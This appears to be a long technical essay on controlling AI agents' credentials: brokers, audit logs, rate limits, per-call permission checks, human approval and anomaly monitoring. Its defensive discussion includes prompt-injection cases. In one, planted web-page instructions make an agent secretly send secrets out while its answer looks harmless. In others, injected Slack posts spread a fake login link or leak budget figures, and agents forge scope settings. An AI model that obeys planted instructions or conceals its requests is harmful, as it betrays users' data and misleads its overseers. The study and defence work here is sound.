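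The test setup determined both the 8,100 and the 1.5. The first is the size of the simulated environment, and the second is the average size of the tasks the simulation assigned. The experiment shows that the code enforces its limits correctly. That is worth checking, and the authors themselves say the important result is that reach doesn't grow with the environment. But the experiment doesn't show that a company could describe its agents' real tasks so precisely. The 200,000 forgeries add little, since random guesses shouldn't get past any sound digital signature.

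The tests used no live model, the broker wasn't connected to any of the toolkits, and VotalAI hasn't released the code. A decision took about 2.6 microseconds on a laptop, which is negligible next to a model's response time. That figure covers only checking whether the action is on the list, and a deployed broker would add a network hop. LLM Shield's full check of a request's content by a model reportedly takes about 190 milliseconds, some 73,000 times as long.

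Their claim to block the confused deputy needs a qualification. They define the threat as an attacker steering an agent into misusing authority that it legitimately holds. What the broker guarantees is weaker:

actions open to a hijacked agent = the actions somebody delegated to it.

If the delegation names one channel, Case B falls outside that set and the broker blocks it. Case C falls inside the set because the broker represents an action as a tool and a resource, so "post to the project channel" is the same action whatever the message contains. Dantuluri and Sundi treat control over the flow of data as a separate and complementary problem. That is reasonable, but "blocked" in their results table should then be read as "blocked outside the delegated task".

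A second limit is that planted text may reach the main agent before it assigns any work. The agent can then delegate whatever its own token allows, and the broker will enforce the permissions the attacker chose.

### The broker as a target

A broker gathers credentials that were scattered across many machines. Posta's gateway keeps a database of every user's tokens for every service, and he calls it a high-value target. Of the eleven threats Hartman lists, he rates only compromise of the delivery component as critical.

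His main example is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to many AI providers and often holds the API keys for all of them. VotalAI lists it as a component of its own product. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) puts the upload at 10:39 UTC and the quarantine about 40 minutes later. The company believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran while building its software. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) also traces the attack to Trivy, through which an API token had leaked.

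Hartman concludes from this that compromising a process which concentrates long-lived credentials is catastrophic. The first-hand reports only partly support that. According to LiteLLM, the malware searched the machine for environment variables, SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords. That could be any machine with the package installed, even as a dependency of other software. The malware did not affect users of the company's hosted service or of the gateway's official container image, the deployment where one would expect the most keys. So a good part of the loss probably came from the scattered keys that a broker is supposed to replace. Hartman's point does hold for gateways installed directly from PyPI, which were exposed.

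The scale of the attack is uncertain. Hartman gives an estimate of more than 300 GB of compressed credentials and about 500,000 corporate identities. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security company Hudson Rock analysed a stolen 153 GB archive and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) adds that the attack may have exposed hundreds of thousands of automated build pipelines. These figures count different things, and the archive may be only part of what the attackers took.

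An attacker may be able to misuse a broker without stealing any credentials from it. Shriki (2026), in *Off Guard*, reports that the security company Wiz scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no authentication. Anyone who found such a gateway could spend the owner's money at the AI providers without seeing the owner's keys. A broker can also expose keys by logging too much. In March, LiteLLM disclosed a bug that could copy the headers of incoming requests, including API keys, into usage logs and traces that administrators could read.

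The second compromise, in October 2026, is closer to what Hartman feared. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces it to a configuration file that somebody at LiteLLM had committed to a public repository on 27 May. The file contained the master key to an internal platform for running agents. Staff noticed, removed the file and listed its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.

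The platform's agents only had to propose code changes on GitHub, but for this it held an unrestricted token belonging to the owner of the company's entire GitHub organisation. On 10 October the attacker used the master key to get into the platform and extracted that token. He used it to collect more tokens from the company's build system, including those of two engineers, and then to switch off the protections on the release repository. On 21 October he started the release with one stolen identity and approved it with another. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen Amazon credentials. Help Net Security reports that this time the malware was also written to pull credentials from LiteLLM gateway databases.

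Revoking one key in May would have prevented this particular attack, and a narrower credential behind the platform very probably would have too. GitHub's short-lived repository tokens, one of Hartman's examples for minting, are enough to propose changes. A thief with the master key could have requested any number of these tokens, but he couldn't have used them to switch off the release protections if they carried no administrative rights.

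## What each use must record, and how records are compared

A broker that handles every call can also log it. The agent's program and the outside service can each keep their own log, and an investigator has to match entries across all three. This works only if the people who set up the logs chose fields that allow entries to be matched.

### The agent's answer is a poor record

When an agent finishes a task, the user usually sees only its answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) tested how much that answer reveals. They placed fake secrets in the input of an agent built on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and asked it to summarise a web page containing planted instructions to send the secrets to the researchers' server. They varied where on the page the instructions were, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it had to send a secret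 whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The server received requests in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 control runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent's answer looked harmless.

The 88.1% figure is a poor guide to deployed agents. The researchers used one small model, put the secrets in plain view and gave the model almost no safety instructions. They also don't explain how they judged an answer to be harmless. The finding about the answers is still believable, because nothing forces a model to mention every request it makes.

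A reliable record therefore has to come from the code that sends the request. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Because a model may misreport what it read or why it acted, they have the program around the model write each entry where the agent can't modify it.

### What an entry needs

An entry for one use of a credential needs at least eight fields. The examples here come from the Slack task.

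| Field | Example | What it lets an investigator do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and session | summary-agent, session 41 | Tell two agents apart, or two runs of the same agent |
| Person | Maria | Find out who delegated the task |
| Credential identifier | slack-token-7 | Revoke the right credential |
| Operation | `chat.postMessage` | Tell a post from a deletion |
| Resource | #project | Notice a post to the wrong channel, as in case B |
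| Decision | Allowed | Tell a completed call from a blocked attempt |
| Time | 09:00:02 | Put events in order |
| Correlation identifier | c-101 | Find the same call in another log |

Hartman's log format includes most of these but leaves out the channel. The agent's request for a token names the channel, but the log keeps only a hash of that request, a short fingerprint that changes if the request changes. Unless somebody also keeps the request, an investigator can't tell whether the broker approved a token for `#engineering` or for the announcements channel.

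Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes the log of an agent that investigates faults in cloud systems. Each tool call produces entries with the tool's name, its full input and output, and identifiers for the call, the agent and the user's overall request. The input would include the channel, but none of the fields Microsoft documents for a tool call identifies the person or the credential.

Each approval needs its own identifier so that the system can count how many times it is used. Shah and Kathrotia cite research on agents that retry a task or resume it after a crash. Such an agent can use one person's approval several times, with a new single-use token each time. Because every token is valid, checking the tokens alone doesn't reveal the repetition. They also cite a study that ran a monitor on existing agent logs, which rarely contained approvals and never contained timestamps. Without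 that information, the monitor flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

Shah and Kathrotia ran their own experiment to compare logs with different amounts of detail. They created 240 runs and put a fault in half of them, using six kinds of fault in equal numbers. A log of tool calls alone was enough to detect 16.7% of the faults, equivalent to one kind out of six. Their full format, which also records where each part of the model's input came from and what the program dropped when it shortened that input, was enough to detect 98.3%. Neither log led to false alarms. But Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the format, and several of the faults happen outside tool calls, so a large gap was almost inevitable. Their test of individual fields is more informative. When they removed the record of where the input came from, the share of faults they could trace to the right step fell from 98.3%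 to 48.3%.

### Keeping secrets out of the log

A log that contains full inputs and outputs can leak secrets itself. The most common flaw Chen and colleagues found in agent skills was a script that prints its own key. A log in Microsoft's format would include that key unless something removed it first, and anyone with access to the log could use the key.

A log should never contain a credential's value, because an identifier is enough to show which credential the agent used. For identifiers that are themselves sensitive, such as channel names, Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes, which nobody can compute without a secret key. If the log used ordinary hashes, someone who saw it could hash the names of all the company's channels and look for a match. Keyed hashes prevent this, and entries about the same channel still have the same hash.

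Message text is harder to deal with. In case C, the budget figures in the text are the only sign that anything went wrong. Including the text in the log would preserve that evidence, but it would also let everyone who can read the log see the budget. Shah and Kathrotia would keep the text in a separate store with its own access controls and put only a hash in the log. An authorised investigator can then retrieve the text and use the hash to check that nobody has changed it.

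A redacted record can still be matched with others if it keeps an identifier. In Slack's *Using the Audit Logs API*, for example, a sample entry for a new channel hides the channel's name but keeps its ID.

### When the log shows the wrong actor

If an agent uses a token issued to a person, the service's log can make it look as if the person acted. *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation*, by Auth0, which sells login and token services, gives the example of an agent that fetches sales data from Salesforce with a user's stored token. Two agents that share a service account cause a similar problem, because the log shows the same account for both.

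Every entry in Slack's audit log has an actor, an action, an entity (the thing acted on) and a context. Slack states that the actor is always a user, which for an app can be the app's bot account, and the context includes details of the app. An investigator can therefore distinguish an app's call from a person's click, but cannot tell which of two programs using the same app made the call. In the Slack task, another team uses the agent's app for reminders, so the reminders and the agent's posts appear under the same name.

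Slack now provides more detail in some cases. When its assistant, Slackbot, acts for a user, the log entry lists Slackbot as the acting agent and includes the location of a related message, according to Slack's *Audit Logs API methods & actions*. Slack also has separate action types for AI apps that send messages or read channels through its own MCP server.

### Naming both the person and the agent

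Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, specify a standard way to put both names in a token. A program sends existing tokens to an authorisation server, the system that issues tokens, and gets a new one back. It must send a subject token, which identifies the person it acts for, and it can add an actor token, which identifies the party that will act. The new token might then contain:

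```
{
  "sub": "maria@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "summary-agent/session-41" },
  "aud": "https://broker.example.com"
}
```

Here `sub` is the person, `act` is the agent acting for her, and `aud` is the service that should accept the token. Jones and colleagues call this delegation. If the program sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation, in which the new token identifies only Maria and the service can't tell the agent from her. The server may also leave out the agent when it receives both tokens, so developers should check the tokens it issues. An optional field in Maria's own token, `may_act`, names a party allowed to act for her, and the server can use it to refuse other agents.

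If the agent passes the task to a sub-agent, the `act` field names the sub-agent and contains another `act` field for the original agent. An investigator can follow this chain backwards. But a service that follows the standard must base its access decision only on the person and the current actor, so it can't refuse a request because an earlier agent in the chain is known to be compromised.

The standard also allows incompatible versions. In the draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that the standard has no consistent format for delegated actors across different kinds of token, and proposes always recording three separate names: the registered app, the person who gave the authority and the actor who uses it. In another draft, *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) add that there are no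 common rules for preserving and checking the chain of actors when several exchanges follow one another.

In the Slack task, the token naming both Maria and the agent reaches the broker but not Slack. The broker can log both names, but Slack can identify only the account behind the stored Slack token. In case C, both names would be correct, because Maria delegated the task and the agent posted the message, but the token would not name the contractor who planted the instruction.

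### Comparing three logs

Suppose the company uses a proxy, so the broker handles every call, and the agent's program gives each call a correlation identifier that the broker also logs. When Slack accepts a post, it returns a timestamp that identifies the message within its channel. If the broker logs this timestamp too, each entry for a successful post can be matched to the exact message in Slack.

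The company would need the message history of each channel for the comparison, because it can't rely on Slack's audit log. The log is available only on Enterprise plans, covers a subset of events and doesn't contain message text. The actions Slack lists for apps, channels and workspaces don't include an ordinary post through `chat.postMessage`. The events for Slack's own MCP server wouldn't help much either, since a thief with the token could call `chat.postMessage` directly.

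These invented entries cover part of one morning:

| Time | Agent's trace | Broker's log | Slack's message history |
|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | Post to #project, c-101 | Allowed, c-101 | Message in #project |
| 09:05 | Post to #announcements, c-102 | Refused, c-102 | No message |
| 09:09 | Post to #project, c-103 | Allowed, c-103; error from Slack | No message |
| 09:12 | No entry | Allowed, c-104, #project | Message in #project |
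| 09:17 | No entry | No entry | Message in #announcements |

The 09:00 post appears in all three logs, as a normal post should. At 09:05 the agent tried to post outside its permitted channel, as in case B, and the broker refused. The missing message at 09:09 isn't suspicious, because Slack returned an error.

At 09:12 the broker accepted a call that the agent's program never logged. Someone may have stolen the agent's placeholder token and used it, or the agent's logging may have failed.

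The 09:17 message has no broker entry, so somebody used a real Slack credential without going through the broker. A program can search for such cases with a simple rule:

uses outside the broker = the app's messages in Slack, minus the messages in the broker's log.

The result doesn't identify who posted the message. It could be the contractor with a stolen token, an engineer with an old copy, or the other team's reminder program, which posts through the same app without using the broker. Every reminder would cause a false alarm, and staff would soon ignore the alarms. If the reminders had their own Slack app, an unmatched message from the agent's app would be worth investigating.

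When a broker issues tokens, an investigator can check only whether the agent had a valid token at the time of use. A busy agent nearly always has one, so the 09:17 message might look normal unless the log also records the approved channel.

Comparing the logs wouldn't reveal case C at all. The 09:00 post could contain the budget figures and the entries would still match.

### What a hash chain proves

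An intruder may try to edit the logs. One defence is append-only storage, where programs can add entries but can't change or delete them. Hartman also keeps the log outside the control of the broker's two main components, so an intruder who takes over either one can't erase old entries.

Hash chaining makes changes detectable. Each entry gets a hash computed from its own content and the hash of the entry before it:

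h(n) = Hash(h(n − 1), entry n).

If the intruder deletes the broker's entry for 09:12, the next entry's hash will no longer match, because it depended on the deleted entry. Anyone who recomputes the chain of hashes will find the mismatch. The same check exposes edited or reordered entries.

Reliably detecting tampering in a hash-chained log requires a trusted copy of the latest hash, stored elsewhere. Without one, an intruder who can rewrite the whole log can delete an entry and recompute every later hash, or remove the newest entries, since the shorter chain is still consistent. Shah and Kathrotia's threat model explicitly excludes an operator who can rewrite the store. They describe another system, the Agent Flight Recorder, that can publish hashes on a public ledger, which makes later rewriting much harder to hide. Hartman lists an attacker who controls both the broker and the log as a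 remaining risk, and he includes hash chaining only in the most advanced version of his design.

An intact chain shows that the entries haven't changed since the program wrote them, but not that they were true or that the log is complete. The broker's log, for example, has no entry for 09:17, yet its chain is still valid. AWS offers a similar check that detects whether anyone has modified or deleted CloudTrail log files since they were delivered. Shah and Kathrotia also leave two attacks on completeness unsolved. An attacker can flood the log with events or steer the agent towards a channel that nobody logs.

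Keeping these records takes little time or storage. In their measurements, writing a chained entry for an action typically took 22.1 microseconds, and entries averaged 711 bytes. An agent that makes 4,000 calls an hour would produce less than 3 MB of entries in that time, plus any full text the company stores separately.

### Missing and late entries

The comparison depends on the service's log, which may have gaps. AWS's *How CloudTrail works* states that the log files contain calls from services that support CloudTrail, so calls to any other service are missing. Even for supported services, the log may omit important actions, because trails don't record data events by default, according to AWS's *What are the differences between data events and management events in CloudTrail?* Data events include reading or deleting a stored file and changing a database item.

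For an agent that works with files, this default removes most of the evidence. If someone takes its credential and deletes a thousand files without using the broker, neither the broker's log nor a default trail records the deletions. The rule that finds unmatched entries then returns nothing, just as it would on a day without an attack.

Even when a log entry exists, it may arrive too late to prevent harm. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail log files* gives an average delay of about five minutes between a call and the delivery of its log entry, which AWS doesn't guarantee. An agent making 4,000 calls an hour makes about 333 in that time. A company that compares logs every few minutes could revoke a stolen Slack token fairly quickly, but some employees might already have typed their passwords into the fake login page.

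## Rate limits, spending caps and rules on individual calls

Comparing logs reveals a harmful call only after the service has carried it out, but a broker that handles every call can refuse some of them. The simplest reason to refuse a call is that the agent has already made too many.

### The token bucket

Many rate limits use the token bucket algorithm. (These tokens are counters, not access tokens.) The bucket holds at most b tokens and gains r tokens per unit of time until it is full. AWS's *Request throttling for the Amazon EC2 API* describes a version for API calls in which each request removes one token, and requests fail when the bucket is empty. After a quiet period long enough to fill the bucket, an agent can make b calls at once, but then only r calls per unit of time.

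In any period of length t, the agent starts with at most b tokens and gains at most rt more, so

calls allowed in time t ≤ b + rt.

Aboul-Magd, in *T-Spec Examples for Audio-Video Bridging*, gives the same bound for data on a network. If each call can expose up to s records, and somebody stops the agent after a time D, then

records lost ≤ s(b + rD).

Suppose an agent looks up customers in a database and gets 100 records per call. Its bucket holds 20 tokens and gains one a minute. If an attacker takes control of the agent and staff notice after 30 minutes, the agent will have made at most 20 + 30 = 50 calls and read 5,000 records. Without a limit, at ten calls a second, it could have made 18,000 calls and read 1.8 million records.

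| Limit | Records lost if staff notice after 30 minutes | Records lost if staff notice after 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| None, ten calls a second | 1,800,000 | 86,400,000 |
| b = 20, r = 4,000 an hour | 202,000 | 9,602,000 |
| b = 20, r = 1 a minute | 5,000 | 146,000 |

The middle row is for an agent as busy as the one in the earlier examples. A limit high enough for that agent's work also allows an attacker the same amount of activity, so tight limits suit only agents that do little.

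The most an attacker can take also grows until someone notices the attack. At one call a minute and 100 records a call, an attacker could read about 4.3 million records in 30 days without the broker refusing any calls.

### When one call is enough

A full token bucket always allows the next call, and one call can do a lot of damage. According to *ec2 throttling and batch operations*, a customer's question on AWS's support forum, a single request can terminate up to 1,000 rented servers. If that request uses one token, a bucket of 20 tokens doesn't prevent it.

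AWS sets lower limits for calls that change something than for calls that only read, and even lower ones for the changes that use the most resources. Amazon ECS, which runs programs in containers, allows a burst of 20 calls that modify a cluster, then one call a second. These limits reduce the number of destructive calls but don't stop the first one.

A better method is to require more tokens for larger requests. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter on networks, describes a variation in which sending data uses one token per byte. A broker could similarly require one token per server. A request to terminate 1,000 servers would then need 1,000 tokens, which a bucket of 20 can never hold. The broker must know the size in advance, which is easy if the request lists the servers but hard if the request is to delete everything in a folder.

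Charging by size works only if harm grows with size. In cases B and C, the agent can cause the harm with one short message.

### Spending caps and shared limits

A spending cap can limit each payment or the total over a period, and an agent that handles money needs both. With a limit of $200 per payment and the small bucket above, a hijacked agent could still spend $10,000 in half an hour. A total cap of $1,000 a day would stop it after five $200 payments.

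The broker has to deduct each amount from the budget before it sends the payment. Otherwise two agents could check the budget at the same moment, find $200 left, and both spend it.

Rate limits have a similar problem when a company runs many agents. If each of 40 agents has its own small bucket, together they can make up to 2,000 calls in half an hour, or 200,000 records. An attacker who can make an agent start sub-agents may be able to raise that total at will.

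One solution is a shared limit. For Amazon ECS, AWS counts requests per account in each region, so agents that use the same account and region share one limit. But one hijacked agent can use it up and stop the others from working. A company can avoid this by giving each agent its own smaller limit under the shared one.

Shared limits don't stop an attacker from combining the permissions of several agents, a threat that Hartman rates as high. For example, one agent might be allowed to read the budget and another to post in the contractor's channel. His draft recommends looking for suspicious patterns across agents, but only in its most advanced version. A new system also needs time to learn what is normal.

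### Which tools, and with which values

Stopping a payment to the wrong account requires a check on the account number in the call. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports that popular frameworks for building agents don't do this by default. Mellafe Zuvic, an independent security researcher, read the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and a toolkit from the payments company Stripe. He followed a tool call from the model's output to its execution, looking for a check that would refuse unauthorised values.

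All of the systems Mellafe Zuvic examined control which tools the model can call, which he calls capability gating. By default, none of them checks whether a call is allowed with the specific values the model supplied. LangChain finds the tool by name, usually checks that the arguments have the right form, and runs it. That check would accept an attacker's account number, because it has the right form too. Stripe's toolkit can also restrict the permitted actions and the scope of the API key, but it passes on whatever amount and customer the model supplied. Mellafe Zuvic didn't examine Stripe's remote server, which may check more. Developers have to add the missing check themselves, as they do with the toolkits that Dantuluri and Sundi tested.

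His own control, ScopeGate, makes these checks before a tool runs:

1. The tool must be in the policy.
2. Any restricted argument must have a value on its list of allowed values.
3. An amount of money must be a finite number between zero and a ceiling.
4. If repeating the action could do harm, the surrounding program must supply an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognise a repeated request.

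ScopeGate refuses everything else, including any call that causes an error in the checks.

To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic scripted a model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a simulated shop, but ScopeGate refused the identical call because only the merchant's own account was on the list. ScopeGate also refused 48 prepared attacks that used methods like invisible characters and misspelled tool names. These attacks had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number" as an amount. Computers treat that value as neither above nor below any ceiling, so a check for amounts above the ceiling let it through.

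He then let the model GLM-5.2 attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and gave it the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorised attempts, all of which failed. In a simulated payment task, three other models each attempted an unauthorised payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate refused them all.

These results mainly show that the code works, since a correct list of accounts will always exclude an attacker's account. It would be more useful to know how often ScopeGate blocks legitimate work. It allowed all ten harmless calls in the main test and four more in a separate one, but that is far too few calls to tell. The published algorithm also keeps no running total, so an agent could make any number of refunds just under the ceiling.

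### Taking the customer's identity from the credential

A list of allowed values still leaves the model to choose among them. This was the problem in the experiment by Baig and colleagues, where the agent was working on one hotel for a user who had access to three. The service granted all 26 requests that went outside the task because it correctly found that the user had access.

Their solution is to remove the hotel from the tool's arguments and take it from the credential:

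1. The login server issues a signed token that lists the hotels the user may access.
2. A gateway deletes any claims about identity that the caller has added to the request's headers.
3. The tool server verifies the signature and reads the hotels from the token.
4. It restricts every database query to those hotels, including every table that the query joins.

The last step matters because one hotel's records can refer to another hotel's data. The hotels shared a guest registry, so in one relationship between tables, 15.72% of rows pointed to another hotel's record. Filtering only the first table would have disclosed guests' names and phone numbers.

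The researchers also tried a simpler defence. They kept the argument but told the model never to retrieve another hotel's data, and nothing leaked in 33 trials. They point out that this result is statistically compatible with a leak rate of up to 10%, and that the defence works only if the model follows the instruction. They tested it only with Claude Opus 5 and three GPT-5.6 models, all of which had resisted every blatant injection. An older GPT model had followed 18 of 36 such injections and Gemini 3.1 Pro had followed 27 of 36, so the instruction might be less effective with them.

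The agents that forged their scope setting could do so because it was an ordinary file in the test. A signed token should prevent this, and the company's real server refused all seven kinds of invalid login that the researchers tried.

The guarantee is weaker than it appears in the experiment. It confines the agent to the hotels listed in the token, but if the token lists several and a tool has to act on one, the agent can choose which. The scope setting in the experiment named only one hotel, and a real session token would have to do the same to confine a hijacked agent to the user's task.

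### Permissions worked out from each call

A credential can fix a value for a whole session, but a date or flight number may change with every call. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) presents a permission system for such values. Each permission combines an action with a resource, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. Resources form a hierarchy, so permission for a year covers all its months.

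When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out from the actual arguments which permissions the call needs. The system then subtracts the ones the user has granted:

remaining = needed − granted.

The system allows the call only if the user has granted everything the agent asks for. If the agent asks for June and July but the user has granted only June, the system refuses the call and shows the user that July is missing.

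Sharma and Grossman demonstrated this by having an agent find a free date in Outlook Calendar, book a flight on Expedia and get a credit card from a payment wallet. The agent started with no permissions. Once it could read June, it still could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could book one particular flight only after the user had granted permission for that flight, and the system then blocked access to the card. The same permissions worked for an agent that used a web browser, because the system covered the forbidden parts of each page before the agent saw them.

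The demonstration shows that such a system can work across several applications, but the researchers triggered the forbidden requests deliberately and didn't measure how often the system would block legitimate work. The system also can't express a limit such as "purchases under $200", which ScopeGate's ceiling handles. Permissions last until the user removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event on a certain date can later delete another event on that date.

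### Asking a person

Some calls are too risky to allow automatically but too useful to forbid. Hartman divides requests to his broker into three tiers.

| Tier | Requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Low-risk, authorised in advance and normal for the agent | The policy decides in under 10 milliseconds |
| Human | Moderate risk or unusual | A person gets a notification, and the broker refuses if nobody answers within five minutes by default |
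| Human with strong authentication | High-risk, destructive or administrative | A person approves and also proves their identity, for example with a security key |

For the highest tier, the draft requires FIDO2 or WebAuthn, login standards in which a device signs a response that works only on the genuine site. It rules out codes sent by text message, which an attacker can trick someone into revealing. This makes the approver hard to impersonate but doesn't ensure that they read requests more carefully. In large organisations, Hartman would send each request to the team responsible for the agent or the service, because people handling a general queue wouldn't know what the agent normally does.

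People who receive many harmless requests tend to start approving them without reading. If only 1% of the busy agent's calls needed approval, somebody would get a request every 90 seconds. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) suggests confirmation for irreversible actions, including sending and publishing. By that standard, every Slack post would need approval.

Hartman lists four measures against approval fatigue:

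- The broker limits how many approval requests an agent can make in a given time.
- It raises an alert if the pattern of requests changes.
- It imposes a pause after a certain number of approvals in a row.
- It occasionally presents a harmless request as suspicious, to check whether the approver is paying attention.

He accepts that these measures reduce the problem without solving it. The draft doesn't specify what happens to requests that arrive during a pause. A long pause would make them fail under the draft's timeout rule, which would stop legitimate work.

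The draft also contradicts itself. Hartman says the risk from manipulated explanations is zero if developers follow the draft, which keeps the agent's explanation out of automatic decisions. But the draft still shows that explanation to the human approver, and a persuasive lie could convince a tired approver.

### Who writes the rules and keeps them up to date

Mellafe Zuvic wants the company that runs the agent to write every rule. No part of a rule may come from a model, even if staff prepare it in advance, because planted text might otherwise add the attacker's account to the list. Sharma and Grossman let a model draft permissions for the user to review. Their system also has a mode called YOLO that automatically grants whatever the agent needs, though they say it isn't secure.

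They also describe a compromise called Conseca, in which a separate model writes the rules for each task using only trusted information, such as the user's request. The model could misunderstand the request, but untrusted documents can't influence it. Conseca breaks Mellafe Zuvic's rule, but it may be the only practical way to set rules for each task, since few users would write a new policy for every weekly summary.

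Rules also go out of date, which Sharma and Grossman consider the main practical limitation of their system. They wrote rules for Outlook's web calendar without Microsoft's help, and a redesign of the page could break those rules. Mistakes can also make a rule too strict or too loose. In their sample rule for a calendar, an operation counts as reading unless its name contains one of six words, such as "create", "add" or "edit". An operation called `delete_event` would need only permission to read, while `get_address` would count as creating something because "address" contains "add".

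Baig and colleagues found three errors in their own hand-written description of their database, one of which caused the system to return deleted records. They now check the description against the live database in every test run, and other teams could easily do the same.

Rules that are too strict can also weaken security. In the hotel system, one misplaced entry in the user directory made the server reject a person's entire token, which locked them out of hotels they were entitled to see. The researchers relaxed that rule. If a rule wrongly blocked 1% of the busy agent's calls and each blocked call took two minutes to resolve, one person could not keep up. Staff would probably loosen the rule or find a way around it.

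### Cases B and C

In case B, the agent posts a fake login link in the announcements channel. A rule that allows posts only in the project channel prevents this. But if the agent sometimes posts announcements for other tasks, a single list of allowed channels for all tasks would include both, and the link would go out. The rule has to be specific to the task. For example, the program could put the allowed channel in a signed session token when the user starts the task.

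In case C, the tool and the channel are both correct, so only the text is left to check. A ban on links or a limit on length wouldn't block a few budget figures. A ban on amounts of money would, but it would also block legitimate summaries that mention costs. The company could replace the free text with a form that has fields for titles and deadlines, although an attacker might still hide a figure in a title.

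Keeping the agent from reading the budget is more effective. A permission limited to the week's project documents would do this, even if the same credential can also open the budget. But if Maria asks for a summary that compares the project's progress with its budget, the agent needs to read both. Rules on operations, resources and allowed values then can't separate the figures she wants from the ones the contractor wants, though a rule that also used provenance might.

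A human approver might not notice either. Hartman's approver sees the agent's identity, the action, the scope and the explanation, but not the message, so case C would look like a routine post to the right channel. A proxy could show the approver the full text, but the approver would still need to know which figures are confidential and that the contractor can read the channel.

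## Detecting stolen or abnormal credential use

Rules that restrict an agent's calls require someone to decide in advance what the agent may do. A monitor can instead compare each use of a credential with its past uses and raise an alarm if they differ greatly. This method is much better at detecting thieves than at detecting agents hijacked by prompt injection, and it works better for ordinary programs than for agents.

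### Building a baseline and scoring a use

A baseline is a statistical description of a credential's past use. It usually covers the caller (the program or machine that presents the credential), the network address, the operation, the number of calls, the time of day and the order of operations. For each new use, the monitor works out how unusual each of these is and combines the results into a score.

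One simple method gives rare values more points:

score = sum over all features of log₂(1 / share of past uses with this value).

A value found in half of past uses adds one point, and a value found in one use out of 1,024 adds ten. Suppose programs have used the Slack token 1,024 times, always from the company's own network. Eight of the uses were outside working hours. Another 32 were the other team's reminders in the announcements channel, and the rest were posts to the project channel. If the monitor treats a new network address as a one-in-1,024 event, the scores are roughly these:

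| Use | Network | Hour | Channel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal post | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Case A: stolen token, announcements channel, 3 a.m. | 10 | 7 | 5 | 22 |
| Case A: stolen token, project channel, working hours | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Case B: injected post to the announcements channel | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Case C: injected budget figures in the project channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an alarm threshold of eight, the monitor catches the thief even when he imitates the agent's normal posts, because his computer has a different address. Catching case B would require a threshold of five or lower, which would also set off an alarm for every reminder, and no threshold would catch case C.

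A monitor can check the volume of calls by comparing the last hour's total with earlier hours, and their order by estimating how often one operation follows another. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an intrusion into Azure, Microsoft's cloud, that checking the order of calls might have helped detect. The attacker had valid credentials for two service principals, which are identities for applications. The attacker used one to map the victim's resources, making more than 300 successful requests over about 15.5 hours, and the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations in 35 minutes. Most of the destruction took about seven minutes.

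The mapping averaged one request every three minutes, too few to trigger most volume alarms. But if the application had never listed the company's resources before, the first few requests were unusual. Assuming the mapping came first, an alarm on those requests would have given staff hours to react, rather than the minutes they would have had after an alarm at the first deletion. A monitor that scored each identity separately would still have had to connect the two identities.

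### Why agents make poor baselines

Baselines work well for a program with a fixed routine. The UK's Planning Inspectorate had left an application's Microsoft credential in public code for 18 months without noticing, according to ITPro's *Researchers ‘god-tier’ flaws and leaked credentials in UK government’s open source codebases*. A security researcher made a single request to check whether the credential still worked. The agency says its monitoring tools detected the request immediately and that it fixed the problem within 20 minutes of his report. This suggests that a single use can stand out when a credential is rarely used.

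An agent's calls vary with its task. The Slack agent might read five documents one week and 200 the next because Maria asked for a quarterly review. It might use a tool for the first time because a document mentions it. Both uses are legitimate but would score as unusual against a baseline. The company could keep a separate baseline for each kind of task, but each would rest on less data, and there would be no data for a new kind of task.

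After a model update, an agent may read more files before it acts or call the same tools in a different order, so a monitor using the old baseline flags normal work. If the monitor then builds a new baseline from live traffic, it may include an ongoing attack as normal behavior. Developers can first run the updated model on old tasks to see how its calls have changed, but this won't cover tasks that nobody has tried yet.

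Speed is also less informative when a company runs its own agents. ARTEX is an open-source program for testing defences, in which language models plan and carry out attacks towards a goal that the operator sets. It became popular with hackers in 2026. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports Microsoft's finding that ARTEX's bursts of varied requests and rapid retries stand out in logs, even when attackers change their network addresses. The NCSC similarly said that such tools "trade stealth for speed", but warned that future ones might not. Bursts and retries stand out where the normal users are people, but a company's own agents also make them.

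A monitor for agents should give the most weight to the caller and its network, because these change least from task to task and theft usually changes both.

### How METR missed three weeks of theft

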